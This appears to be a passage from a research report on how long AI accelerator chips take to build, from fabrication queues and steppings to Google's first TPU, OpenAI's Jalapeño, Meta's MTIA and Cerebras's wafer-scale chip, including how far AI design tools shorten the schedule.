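A wafer spends most of its time in the factory waiting. Wafers travel in lots of up to 25, and a lot moves on only when its last wafer is done. In Leachman's example, a lithography machine takes about a minute per wafer but may hold the lot for 45 minutes. The lot then queues for the next machine, and the queues get longer as the factory gets busier. A factory that starts 4,000 lots a month and has 12,000 in progress takes three months to finish each one.

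Companies can pay to jump these queues with "hot lots", which Wong and colleagues say cut several weeks from the schedule. Processing time limits the saving. SemiWiki forum user jms_embedded estimated that each layer takes one to two days, with machines working for about 5 to 16 hours and queueing taking up the rest. By this rough estimate, 100 layers take at least three to ten weeks, however much the customer pays.

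Priority also works only for a few wafers, because each hot lot makes other lots wait longer. According to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, a factory can finish every wafer in close to the minimum time only by making fewer wafers. A company can therefore rush its first silicon through the factory, but probably not the thousands of wafers needed for volume deployment, which also have to wait for factory and memory capacity.

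### Packaging, bring-up and second steppings

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon. To build larger accelerators, designers put several pieces in one package. An assembly plant mounts them on a base with very fine wiring, usually next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. All the parts have to be ready and work together. Intel's Ponte Vecchio GPU, which combined 47 active pieces of silicon from five manufacturing processes, came out years late and performed far below its original targets. For a simpler design, packaging the first samples probably adds weeks rather than months.

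Bring-up starts when the packaged chips reach the laboratory. Engineers attach them to test boards, measure the electrical signals, and load the software that programmers prepared on emulators. If something goes wrong, they first look for a software workaround. If the chip doesn't start at all, they have to find out why before they can test anything else. Bring-up took 22 days for the first TPU, but OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production nine months after tape-out.

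Chips also go through high-temperature stress tests to find those that would fail early. Wong and colleagues give an average of 72 to 168 hours for these tests, and up to 1,000 hours (about six weeks) for chips in aircraft and cars.

If bring-up uncovers a fault that software can't avoid, the company has to make a new stepping. For a small fault, it may need to change only a few layers of wiring, and engineers can sometimes test the repair first by using an ion beam to cut and add wires on an existing chip. For a larger fault, the engineers return to the RTL, repeat the verification and layout, and usually order a full new set of masks. Intel's long-delayed Sapphire Rapids server processor reached stepping E5.

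A second stepping, or revised version of the chip, has to go through the factory again. If engineers take two months to find a fault, fix it and check the repair, manufacturing takes two to three months, and packaging takes one, the corrected chip arrives five to six months after the first. This delay would have extended the schedule of Google's first TPU from 15 months to 20 or 21.

### What money and staff can shorten

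| Stage | What shortens it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Experienced architects, more simulation | Waiting for a settled algorithm |
| Detailed design | More engineers, bought blocks | Fitting the blocks together |
| Verification | More engineers, emulators, rented computers | Faults that appear only in the complete system |
| Layout | Better software, an older process | Returns to the RTL |
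| Masks | Faster writing machines | 10 to 30 hours of writing per mask |
| Fabrication | Hot lots, a process with fewer layers | 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer |
| Packaging | Fewer pieces of silicon | Assembly and testing |
| Bring-up | Software written in advance | Stress tests of a fixed length |
| Second stepping | Better verification, smaller changes | Another trip through the factory |

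Extra spending speeds up the design stages more than the others, but only up to a point. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designer productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the engineering effort per chip rises by 25% a year and doubles roughly every three years. Engineers are also scarce. About a third of US semiconductor workers are over 55, and fewer students are choosing electrical engineering.

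Processing a chip with 100 layers takes three to ten weeks. The first masks add about ten days and stress tests add three to seven, so each trip through the fab takes a minimum of roughly 5 to 12 weeks, before packaging. A company that needs two trips has to wait this long twice, so avoiding a second trip can save more time than hurrying the first.

### How Google built the first TPU in 15 months

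Before 2013, Google had concluded that it could run the few programs suited to special hardware almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. Its engineers changed their minds after a forecast that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google then bought GPUs for training and started a high-priority project to build an inference chip. The goal was ten times better performance for the money than GPUs. The team tried FPGAs first, but dropped them because they could not compete with the GPUs of the time.

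*In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google's conference slides by Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), dates the start of the TPU project to 2014. The factory was already making the chips late that year, so the team reached tape-out in less than a year. The team was still hiring RTL designers and verification engineers while it built the chip.

Several decisions made this possible:

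- **Inference only.** This avoided the problem of keeping many chips in step, and it allowed 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit multiplier can take a sixth of the area and energy of a 16-bit floating-point one.
- **An older process.** The TPU used a 28-nanometre process, as did Nvidia's K80 GPU, while Intel was already making server CPUs at 22 nanometres. At 40 to 50 mask layers, the chip needed about half the factory time of a 5-nanometre one.
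- **A simple design.** The systolic array repeated one small unit many times, and the chip had very little control logic, which is difficult to design. The server sent the TPU its instructions, so the chip did not need circuits to fetch them.
- **A card for existing servers.** Google put the TPU on a card that fitted into a disk-drive slot and used a standard connection. It did not need a new server, and each existing one could hold up to four cards.
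- **Existing applications.** Programmers had written Google's neural networks in TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, usually in 100 to 1,500 lines of code. A compiler translated them for the TPU, so the programmers did not have to rewrite them.

The first silicon also needed no corrections, which saved the five or six months that a second stepping might have taken. Good engineering and a simple chip probably helped, but so did luck, since about 70% of the industry's chips needed corrections even in better years.

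Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two chips on a K80 card. They used six of Google's own applications, which represented 95% of its neural-network inference. The table shows speed relative to the CPU:

| Application | K80 GPU | TPU | TPU relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network A | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Simple layered network B | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
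| Recurrent network A | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent network B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional network A | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional network B | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The GPU did badly partly because users were waiting for answers. The developers of network A required 99% of responses within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU had to process requests in batches of 16 and reached only 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU handled batches of 200 and reached 80%.

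Some of the comparisons overstate the TPU's advantage. The 29-fold advantage over GPUs in performance per watt excludes the host server's power use, and including it reduces the advantage to 14 to 16 times. The CPU programs mostly used floating-point numbers, and rewriting one of them for 8-bit arithmetic made it about 3.5 times faster. Nvidia also responded quickly, and by the time the paper came out in 2017, its P40 GPU could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak of 92 trillion.

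Because of the short schedule, Google also left out support for sparsity and many power-saving features. Without those power-saving features, a TPU at 10% load used 88% of its full-load power. The schedule also influenced the size of the main on-chip memory, which the designers set at 24 megabytes partly to simplify the compiler. Better software later needed only 14 megabytes.

The largest sacrifice was main memory speed. The TPU used ordinary DDR3 memory, which delivered 34 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for the K80. Memory speed limited four of the six applications, which explains why recurrent network B ran no faster than on the GPU. On average, the matrix unit did useful work at only 23% of its peak rate.

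Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU that they could have designed in a longer project, using the same type of memory as the K80 GPU. It would have run Google's mix of applications 3.2 times as fast as the TPU Google built, including the time spent communicating with the server. The chip would have been about 10% larger, though a smaller on-chip memory could have recovered that area. The better TPU would have been about 49 times as fast as the GPU, while the one Google built was 15 times as fast. The GPU's disadvantage against custom hardware was therefore at least 49-fold, and the rushed chip reduced it to about threefold.

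### Why a training chip is harder today

Google's second TPU, its first for training, took about two and a half years from decision to deployment. That was twice as long as the original TPU took, although the company now had an experienced team and a working compiler. The new chip needed floating-point arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, and links to connect 256 chips into one supercomputer.

A company building a training chip now would face additional difficulties. The first TPU was a single piece of silicon, less than half the size of the Haswell CPU, that drew 40 watts when busy and used ordinary memory. AMD's MI455X, a GPU planned for late 2026, has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon. It combines 2- and 3-nanometre processes, stacks some of the pieces, and has the latest high-bandwidth memory and very fast connections to other chips. A training chip does not have to copy all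 of this, but today's models need far more memory than the first TPU had. Its 8 gigabytes easily held any network in Google's 2016 survey, while Llama 3 70B would need about 70 gigabytes even with 8-bit weights.

GPUs have also improved. Google could give up two thirds of the TPU's potential speed and still beat the GPU by a factor of 15, because GPUs then had no matrix units. A chip for today's transformers would lose its advantage if it gave up that much. Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia's Blackwell systems in work per watt was less than twofold, so a rushed version that ran at a third of the speed would have been worse than the GPUs it was meant to replace. Designers of such chips therefore need an advanced manufacturing process, fast memory and careful tuning, all of which take time.

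An algorithm with a large hardware penalty would give designers more freedom. If a well-designed chip could run it 50 times more efficiently than a GPU, a simple chip on an older process might still be 10 or 15 times more efficient. The company could then take many of Google's shortcuts, provided that the models fitted into cheaper memory and training didn't need very fast links between chips.

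## How far AI shortens chip design: OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI announced in June 2026, is the most prominent case of AI speeding up the design of an advanced chip. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes no company has developed a high-performance chip faster. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for such a chip. Chips for a new algorithm might arrive about a year sooner if AI explained the difference and other companies could copy the method, but the project's full dates suggest a smaller saving.

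### Nine months, two and a half years, or three and a half

OpenAI's nine months start with the first RTL, the detailed description of a chip's behaviour, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covered the company's talk live. OpenAI already had a team and a plan by then. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD* put the team at around 20 engineers in late 2024. In February 2025, nine months before tape-out, Reuters reported in an article on TechCentral that the team had grown to 40 and would finalise the design over the next few months. The article described a systolic array, high-bandwidth memory and a 3-nanometre process, all of which Jalapeño has.

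| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | Richard Ho, now head of hardware, joins from Google | TechCentral |
| Mid-2024 | Hiring of the chip team and design work begin | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL, counting back nine months from tape-out | ServeTheHome |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
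| June 2026 | OpenAI shows working samples | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Second stepping in the factory | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | OpenAI |
| Late 2027 | Most of the scheduled output | Shan and colleagues |

The same project therefore took nine months from first RTL to tape-out, but about 16 months from first hiring to tape-out. The planned first deployment comes about two and a half years after first hiring, and most of the scheduled output about three and a half years after. Some preparation came even before that hiring, because Ho joined at least 21 months before tape-out.

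Accounts differ on when the first chips came back. OpenAI's conference timeline shows its Codex coding model running on the chip in early 2026. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had only had actual silicon for three months, which would mean it arrived in May, six months after tape-out. Reuters had reported six months as the usual wait for a company that doesn't pay extra for faster manufacturing.

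The later stages have been delayed. In early 2025 OpenAI was aiming for mass production in 2026, but by August 2026 production was scheduled to increase gradually through 2027. The first deployment is still within the window that OpenAI and Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, announced in October 2025. Deployment was to start in the second half of 2026 and eventually total 10 gigawatts (Cherney and Bajwa, 2025, *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*).

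Broadcom has since started shipping the chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place this year. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* describes talks to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that OpenAI would lease. None of these reports describes the chips serving customers.

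The number of chips can be roughly estimated from their power use. A rack of 128 Jalapeño chips and the rack of host computers beside it together draw about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would run roughly 240,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. The next goal that Shan and colleagues report is 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects OpenAI to deploy more than a gigawatt in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*. One gigawatt would run about 800,000 chips.

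### What OpenAI built

Jalapeño does its arithmetic on a single piece of silicon about as large as a lithography machine can print. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process. A smaller piece handles the connections to other chips, and the package holds 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. The matrix units are systolic arrays, in which the weights stay in place while the inputs move past them, as in Google's TPUs. But they also accept smaller matrices without losing much speed.

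The memory layout differs more from a GPU's. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes 64 slices of cores, each paired with its own slice of the memory. During inference the chip works roughly like this:

1. The software places each part of the model's weights, and the stored context of each conversation, in the memory slice next to the cores that will use it.
2. Each core slice reads from its own memory slice over a short path.
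3. A dedicated network combines the partial results from different slices.
4. A second, general network carries everything else, including traffic to other chips.

On a GPU, memory requests pass through a shared system with long delays. Programmers hide the delays by giving each core a lot of work at a time, which usually means large batches. Jalapeño's delays are shorter, so it can get closer to its peak speed when serving only a few users.

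Jalapeño's peak figures are less unusual. It performs up to 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second at a rated 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. One compute die of Nvidia's Rubin performs up to 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. Most of Jalapeño's advantage in arithmetic must therefore come from higher utilisation.

OpenAI tested the chip on three open models against Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems. Every request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

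| Model | Throughput per kilowatt, relative to Nvidia | Time to complete a request (Jalapeño / Nvidia) | Fastest speed for one user, tokens per second (Jalapeño / Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

OpenAI also advertises 54 to 104 times more throughput per kilowatt for Jalapeño at the fastest speed Nvidia's systems could reach. A GPU system serves very few users at once at that speed, so the ratio is a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparison also depends on whether the systems use speculative decoding (guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together). When Nvidia's system used it on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's lead in throughput per kilowatt fell from 1.7-fold to 1.5-fold, and its lead in completion time fell from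 3.6-fold to 2.2-fold.

Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They note that a single question and answer is an easier test than a long agent session, which puts more strain on the software that stores and reuses earlier context.

### What AI did

OpenAI credits AI with exploring possible implementations, shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and improving the arithmetic circuits. Futurum Group reports that Ho described the method at a forum run by the design-software company Synopsys. The engineers start hundreds of AI agents in the evening. Overnight the agents run verification, try to shrink circuits, and work on timing closure, which means getting every signal to arrive within a clock tick. They look through the logs for the cause of each failure, change the settings of the design tools and try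 again. An engineer who starts a long tool run in the afternoon and reads the result the next morning gets one attempt a day, so the agents save most of the waiting between attempts.

OpenAI's team also wrote hardware in XLS, a language that lets engineers describe a circuit at a higher level than RTL. According to ServeTheHome, they made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. This flexibility could let designers of a chip for a new algorithm wait longer before committing to one version of the algorithm.

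Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and of the vector units by 8%. The new blocks also had better timing and used less power, though OpenAI did not give the exact test conditions. If, for illustration, the two kinds of unit filled half of the chip, the saving would be 4% to 5% of its area. That space would be useful to a company short of electrical power, but saving it improves the chip without making it ready sooner.

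OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the company's podcast that the models found further savings in components people had already optimised, which took weeks off the schedule. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he did not think any of these savings was beyond human designers. All About Circuits reports that he also told CNBC the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us".

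AI had a clearer effect on software. OpenAI's production plan did not include the three benchmark models, and each needed its own kernels. With Codex, the team brought all three to high performance within two months. Some of the kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and OpenAI checks them with correctness tests and a tool that looks for programming errors. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those human experts wrote. The gain for a whole model would be smaller.

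DeepSeek R1 was a small test of how fast software can adapt to a change in the algorithm. It uses an attention variant that OpenAI had no kernel for, and Codex wrote a fast one without help from the company's kernel engineers. In less than two weeks of further work, throughput more than doubled at some settings. The team could also test kernels on a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, so not every experiment needed one of the scarce sample chips.

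OpenAI designed the chip with this division of labour in mind. Its programming model makes the location of data and the traffic between cores explicit, which is tedious for people but gives an AI system a well-defined search problem. The same approach could help with a new algorithm on existing GPUs, where good sparse kernels have taken years to appear. However, all three models are transformers that rely on dense arithmetic, so their success doesn't show that AI could find fast kernels for an algorithm with irregular memory access. There may be no arrangement of that algorithm's data that suits the chip.

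### What else made the project fast

Several of the project's advantages had nothing to do with AI. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge. Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking. According to Futurum Group, Broadcom has spent the past decade developing the packaging methods that custom accelerators need, much of it through its work on Google's TPUs. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks.

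The team was also experienced. Ho had helped lead Google's TPU programme, and Thomas Norrie, another of the team's leaders, had worked on TPUs too. Their design for OpenAI belongs to a family of chips they already knew. At Google, Ho also co-invented a method of designing chips with machine learning, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI appoints former Google TPU leader as head of hardware*.

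OpenAI also limited the chip's scope. Jalapeño runs models but is not designed to train them, and the company has no plans to sell it, so it doesn't have to support other companies' programs. OpenAI decided against separate chips for prefill and decode, mainly because the mix of work changes during the day and a fixed split would leave some chips idle. Designing one chip was also less work than designing two.

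Money also helped. Industry sources told Reuters that designing one version of an ambitious chip can cost $500 million, and that software and supporting hardware can double that.

A company building a chip for an unfamiliar algorithm could buy Broadcom's help, limit itself to inference, and reuse memory controllers and network links. But it would have a harder time finding people who had built a similar chip, and it would lack the years of measurements that OpenAI had from serving its own models.

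### Other evidence on AI chip designers

Before Jalapeño, the best-known use of AI in chip design was Google DeepMind's AlphaChip. It does one part of layout, placing large components such as memories within a block of the chip. It places one component at a time, receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding, and improves with practice on many blocks. It takes hours to do a job that can take engineers weeks or months. Google used AlphaChip for 10 blocks of its TPU v5e and 25 blocks of Trillium, and reported that the wires in the Trillium blocks were 6.2% shorter than in layouts by its engineers.

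Researchers disagree about how much better AlphaChip is than older methods. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, found that conventional optimisation and commercial software often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the team had not trained AlphaChip on other blocks first and had given it too little computing power. Either way, AlphaChip automates one step of layout, and its output still goes through the rest.

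In 2025 Google DeepMind described a result closer to OpenAI's circuit work. DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers confirmed that the new version still gave correct answers and planned to include it in a future TPU.

*Design Conductor*, the 2026 paper on an AI agent that designs processors, covers far more of the design process, but for a much smaller chip. The agent turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout of a simple 32-bit processor in 12 hours, without human help. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz and was about as fast as a low-end laptop chip from 2011. The layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so no factory could have made it as drawn.

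A processor of that size would fill a tiny fraction of Jalapeño's main die. Large chips are harder to verify than small ones partly because faults arise between components, which different teams usually design. An agent that builds a whole small processor doesn't face that problem. In the examples so far, AI has automated all of the design of a small processor but only part of the design of a full-scale chip. Both kinds of automation could improve quickly, since AI models are improving quickly.

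### How much one project can prove

Much of the apparent speed of Jalapeño's design comes from when the count starts. Futurum Group's figure of 18 to 24 months covers concept to tape-out. Jalapeño went from concept in late 2024 to tape-out in November 2025, which is about a year, so the saving is 6 to 12 months rather than 9 to 15. A year also agrees with the summary in *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) that OpenAI cut typical development times in half.

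AI's share of the time saved is unknown, because no one built the same chip without it. If AI saved six weeks, an invented figure consistent with Brockman's remark about weeks, it would account for about a quarter of a six-month saving. Broadcom, the experienced team and the narrow scope would account for the rest. But Brockman may have been talking only about the circuit improvements, in which case the agents' overnight verification could have saved much more.

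Google's first TPU, a far simpler chip than Jalapeño, reached tape-out in less than a year around 2014. A small, capable team with a limited goal could evidently move quickly without modern AI tools. Nvidia's Rubin is a better comparison for the period after tape-out. Nvidia completed Rubin's package design in October 2025, a month before OpenAI completed Jalapeño's. By late August 2026, Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI's software had progressed faster than Nvidia's by then, so AI may have helped in the laboratory, but it did not get the chips out of the factory and into data centres sooner.

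OpenAI also has a commercial interest in crediting AI, since it sells the models involved. But the engineers designed Jalapeño with models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are considerably better at long technical tasks. AI may therefore be able to contribute more now than the project suggests, even if OpenAI overstated its contribution in 2025. Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip reaches tape-out faster than the first. In August, OpenAI described that chip as deep in development but gave no dates.

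### Which stages AI shortens

Jalapeño's timeline shows where faster design would make a difference. The table uses the May 2026 date for first silicon.

| Period | Main work | Length | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to February 2025 | Hiring, architecture | about 7 months | Can compare more designs; doesn't hire the team or choose the workload |
| February to November 2025 | RTL, verification, layout | 9 months | Large: faster tests, debugging and circuit improvements |
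| November 2025 to May 2026 | Masks, fabrication, packaging | about 6 months | Almost none |
| May to end of 2026 | Bring-up, qualification, second stepping | about 7 months | Fast kernels; little effect on stress tests or factory time |
| 2027 | Volume production | about 12 months | Little: depends on factories, memory, power and buildings |

The project takes about 29 months from first hiring to planned first deployment. If better AI halved the nine months of RTL, verification and layout, the total would fall to about 24½ months, a saving of 16%. If it eliminated those nine months, the project would still take about 20. Measured to late 2027, when most of the chips should exist, halving the same stages would save 11%.

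AI could have a larger effect indirectly, by finding more faults before tape-out, because avoiding a second stepping can save five to six months. Jalapeño does not yet show this benefit. Shan and colleagues describe the changes in its second stepping, B0, as optimisations, and B0 also gives engineers much better tools for tracing what the chip is doing. B0 was still being manufactured in August, so the few systems due this year may use the first stepping, and most of the 2027 output will probably use B0.

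### Forecasts of faster hardware

The most ambitious forecast is from Chen (2026), a chip architect at the AI accelerator maker Tenstorrent, who argues in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that development could take a third of the time it takes today. Many advanced projects would then take six to nine months, and simpler chips would take less. Chen's main evidence is experience from project reviews. Design problems that used to take weeks to fix, or a quarter in hard cases, now often take days, and even difficult problems with debatable trade-offs take a week or two. Google's reported target is also six to nine months, and Ho hopes to bring hardware schedules closer to those of software.

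If the six to nine months run only to tape-out, the forecast is reasonable, since OpenAI already did the RTL, verification and layout in nine months. If they run to a finished product, they leave almost no time for design, because masks, fabrication and packaging took about six months for Jalapeño. Chen also says that the wait for test chips is starting to fall from months to days, but that can't apply to a complete chip on a leading-edge process, where machine time alone is at least three weeks for 100 layers.

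If everything before tape-out, including hiring and architecture, took a third as long, that part of Jalapeño's schedule would shrink from 16 months to about five. First deployment would then come about 18 months after the first hiring instead of 29. The 13 months between tape-out and first deployment would make up most of the schedule, and a company that wanted to go faster would have to pay for priority in the factory or avoid the second stepping. Chen partly agrees, and expects manufacturing limits to show up much sooner as design speeds up.

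Futurum Group questions who else could repeat the result. It thinks OpenAI needed detailed knowledge of its own workload, a partner that had already industrialised packaging and networking, and private AI tools aimed at the slowest design steps. If any one of these is missing, it expects the schedule to drift back towards the industry norm. The AI tools are probably the easiest to obtain, because design-software companies and AI laboratories want to sell them. Detailed knowledge of the workload is the hardest for a company backing a new algorithm, because no one has yet run that algorithm at scale.

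## From first chips to a large fleet: Cerebras, Groq and in-house programmes

A chip that passes its laboratory tests can be a year or more away from doing a large share of its owner's work. Programmers must write a compiler and fast kernels, and engineers must find the faults that show up only across thousands of machines. The owner also needs factory time, memory, racks, buildings and electricity. Two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, had working chips years before they had many customers, and Microsoft, Meta and Tesla have all delayed or dropped chips of their own.

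### How Meta got one chip into service

The fullest public account of this stage covers the MTIA 2i (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), an inference chip Meta designed for the recommendation models that choose adverts, videos and posts for its users. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) follows one of the company's five most important recommendation models from its first test on the chip to its launch.

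At first the chip delivered half as much performance per dollar as a GPU, counting both purchase and running costs. At launch, eight months later, it delivered 1.8 times as much. The silicon had not changed, so most of the 3.6-fold improvement came from software and from changes to the model:

- Engineers merged neighbouring operations into single kernels and grouped hundreds of small normalisation steps together.
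- They chose the fastest kernel for each shape of matrix, which halved the latency of the dense part of the model.
- The model's developers tried a change that cut throughput by 90%, because the data no longer fitted into on-chip memory. Adding two small layers instead gave a similar gain in accuracy, and those layers did fit.
- Engineers combined pairs of table look-up jobs, which cut the response time that 99% of requests meet from 99 to 86 milliseconds.

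Meta's researchers kept improving the model during those eight months, and the arithmetic it needed per item grew almost sevenfold. A company that tested the chip only in the first month could reasonably have rejected it. An unfamiliar algorithm would probably need at least as much tuning, since programmers would have fewer existing kernels to copy.

Large deployments then exposed problems that a few test boards could not. The MTIA 2i uses cheap low-power memory with no built-in error correction. The chip can correct errors itself, but this slows it down, and the designers had put off deciding whether to use it. When Meta checked 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors. Engineers turned the correction on, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%.

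In 2024, a tougher stress test at Meta caused about 1% of the servers under test to lose contact with a chip. The cause was a deadlock, in which several parts of the system each waited for another to finish. About 0.1% of the production servers running certain models had a similar fault. Engineers fixed it with new firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, so the chip did not need a new stepping. A normal firmware release takes 18 days to reach every machine.

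Meta also found some unexpected gains. After testing about 3,000 chips, it raised the clock speed from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz, which made models 5% to 20% faster. After six months in production, it cut the power allowance for each rack by nearly 40%.

Meta left other features largely unused. The MTIA 2i can skip zeros in the same two-in-four pattern as Nvidia's GPUs, but pruning the largest matrices made Meta's recommendations worse. The chip's 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic in theory and about 1.6 times as fast in practice, but most of Meta's recommendation models still use 16 bits.

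Meta (2026) explains that the number of kernels it needs grows with the variety of its chips and models, and it has built an AI agent, KernelEvolve, to write them. For the newer MTIA 300, which trains recommendation models, engineers wrote the communication software alongside the hardware. Meta (2026) reports that a cluster of 40 of these chips exchanged data 3.9 times faster than an equivalent GPU cluster while training a model with 150 billion weights. That figure covers only communication, so the whole training run would speed up by less.

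### Queues for memory, packaging and power

A large accelerator usually needs wafers from an advanced process, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging method such as TSMC's CoWoS. In August Cerebras (2026) told investors that 3-nanometre wafers, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS were all in short supply. Its chips use none of them, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. In November its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that long waits for GPUs were an opportunity to sell more of its hardware (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

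Suppliers rarely publish their waiting times, but dated announcements give some idea of them:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI signs for Cerebras computing, December 2025 | First OpenAI model runs on it, February 2026 | about 2 months |
| The same contract | Last of the 750 megawatts, due by the end of 2028 | up to 3 years |
| Microsoft signs with Cerebras, October 2026 | First revenue expected, early 2027 | 3 to 5 months |
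| Nvidia unveils its Groq 3 chip, March 2026 | Full production, August 2026 | 5 months |
| Meta plans a chip around expected workloads | The chip reaches production | often 2 years |

These companies already had a chip, suppliers and software. Even they needed years to complete the full order, though the first machines arrived within months.

Small companies are less well placed to secure manufacturing capacity. Cerebras (2026) warned in the prospectus for its May share sale that it buys nearly all its manufacturing through individual purchase orders, with no guaranteed capacity. In an earlier filing, quoted in Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*, it said that TSMC was the only maker of its wafers and that some competitors bought far more from TSMC than it did.

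By August the company said it had secured the wafers it needed. It was also adding assembly lines at three contract manufacturers to raise capacity more than tenfold during 2026. It could pay for this because it had raised $6.4 billion in its share sale and borrowed $1 billion from OpenAI. A start-up with an unproven algorithm would have trouble raising either sum.

Buildings and power are a separate source of delay. Cerebras has more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity, some already running and the rest under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. Its data-centre leases are long, while many of its cloud customers sign short contracts or pay by use, so it would still owe rent on unused capacity if demand fell.

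Companies can save some of this time by reusing equipment. According to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), its next three chips share the same chassis, rack and network design, so each can go into the space prepared for the one before. A cooling system that needs no water supply from the building lets Meta install them in older data centres.

### Cerebras: a chip the size of a wafer

Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole wafer, which factories normally cut into dozens of chips. Its third-generation chip covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and 21 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Cerebras says this is 2,625 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. The Cerebras chip has about 29 times the silicon area of the B200, so it has about 90 times the bandwidth per square millimetre.

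Other companies had tried to make wafer-sized processors and failed to bring one to market. Cerebras had to solve several problems:

- **Connections.** Cerebras worked out how to run wires across the gaps between the areas that a lithography machine prints one at a time.
- **Defects.** Every wafer has flaws, and a chip this large is certain to contain some. The design includes spare cores, and the chip switches off faulty ones and routes data around them.
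- **Power, packaging and cooling.** Engineers had to power a chip the size of a dinner plate, keep it from cracking, and cool all of it evenly.

The architecture also suits unstructured sparsity. Each core has its own local memory and starts work when data arrives. In training, the system can stream the weights across the wafer, and each core multiplies them by the activations it holds. The system does not send weights that are zero, so no core spends time on them.

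Cerebras researchers tested the idea in 2023 on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They kept 75% of the weights at zero during pre-training, then let all of them vary while fine-tuning the model for particular tasks. Pre-training took 2.5 times fewer operations, with no significant loss of accuracy on those tasks. Skipping the zero weights in every operation would have given a fourfold reduction, so about a fifth of the original arithmetic must have stayed dense. The fine-tuned model was dense, so it took no less computation to run.

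In 2024 Cerebras and Neural Magic, a company that specialised in sparse models, retrained Meta's Llama 2 7B with 70% of its weights set to zero. They reported that training on Cerebras's chip sped up by close to the theoretical amount. These results suggest that an existing commercial chip could remove much of the hardware penalty for moderately sparse training, though they came from the chip's maker and the models were small. The chip might help less with the far sparser networks that Gao and colleagues trained, because much of the arithmetic in that training stays dense.

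Sparse training did not make the company successful. Its history, mostly from the prospectus, runs as follows:

| Date | Event | Revenue that year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Founders incorporate the company | none |
| 2019 | First revenue | limited |
| 2020 | First systems delivered | limited |
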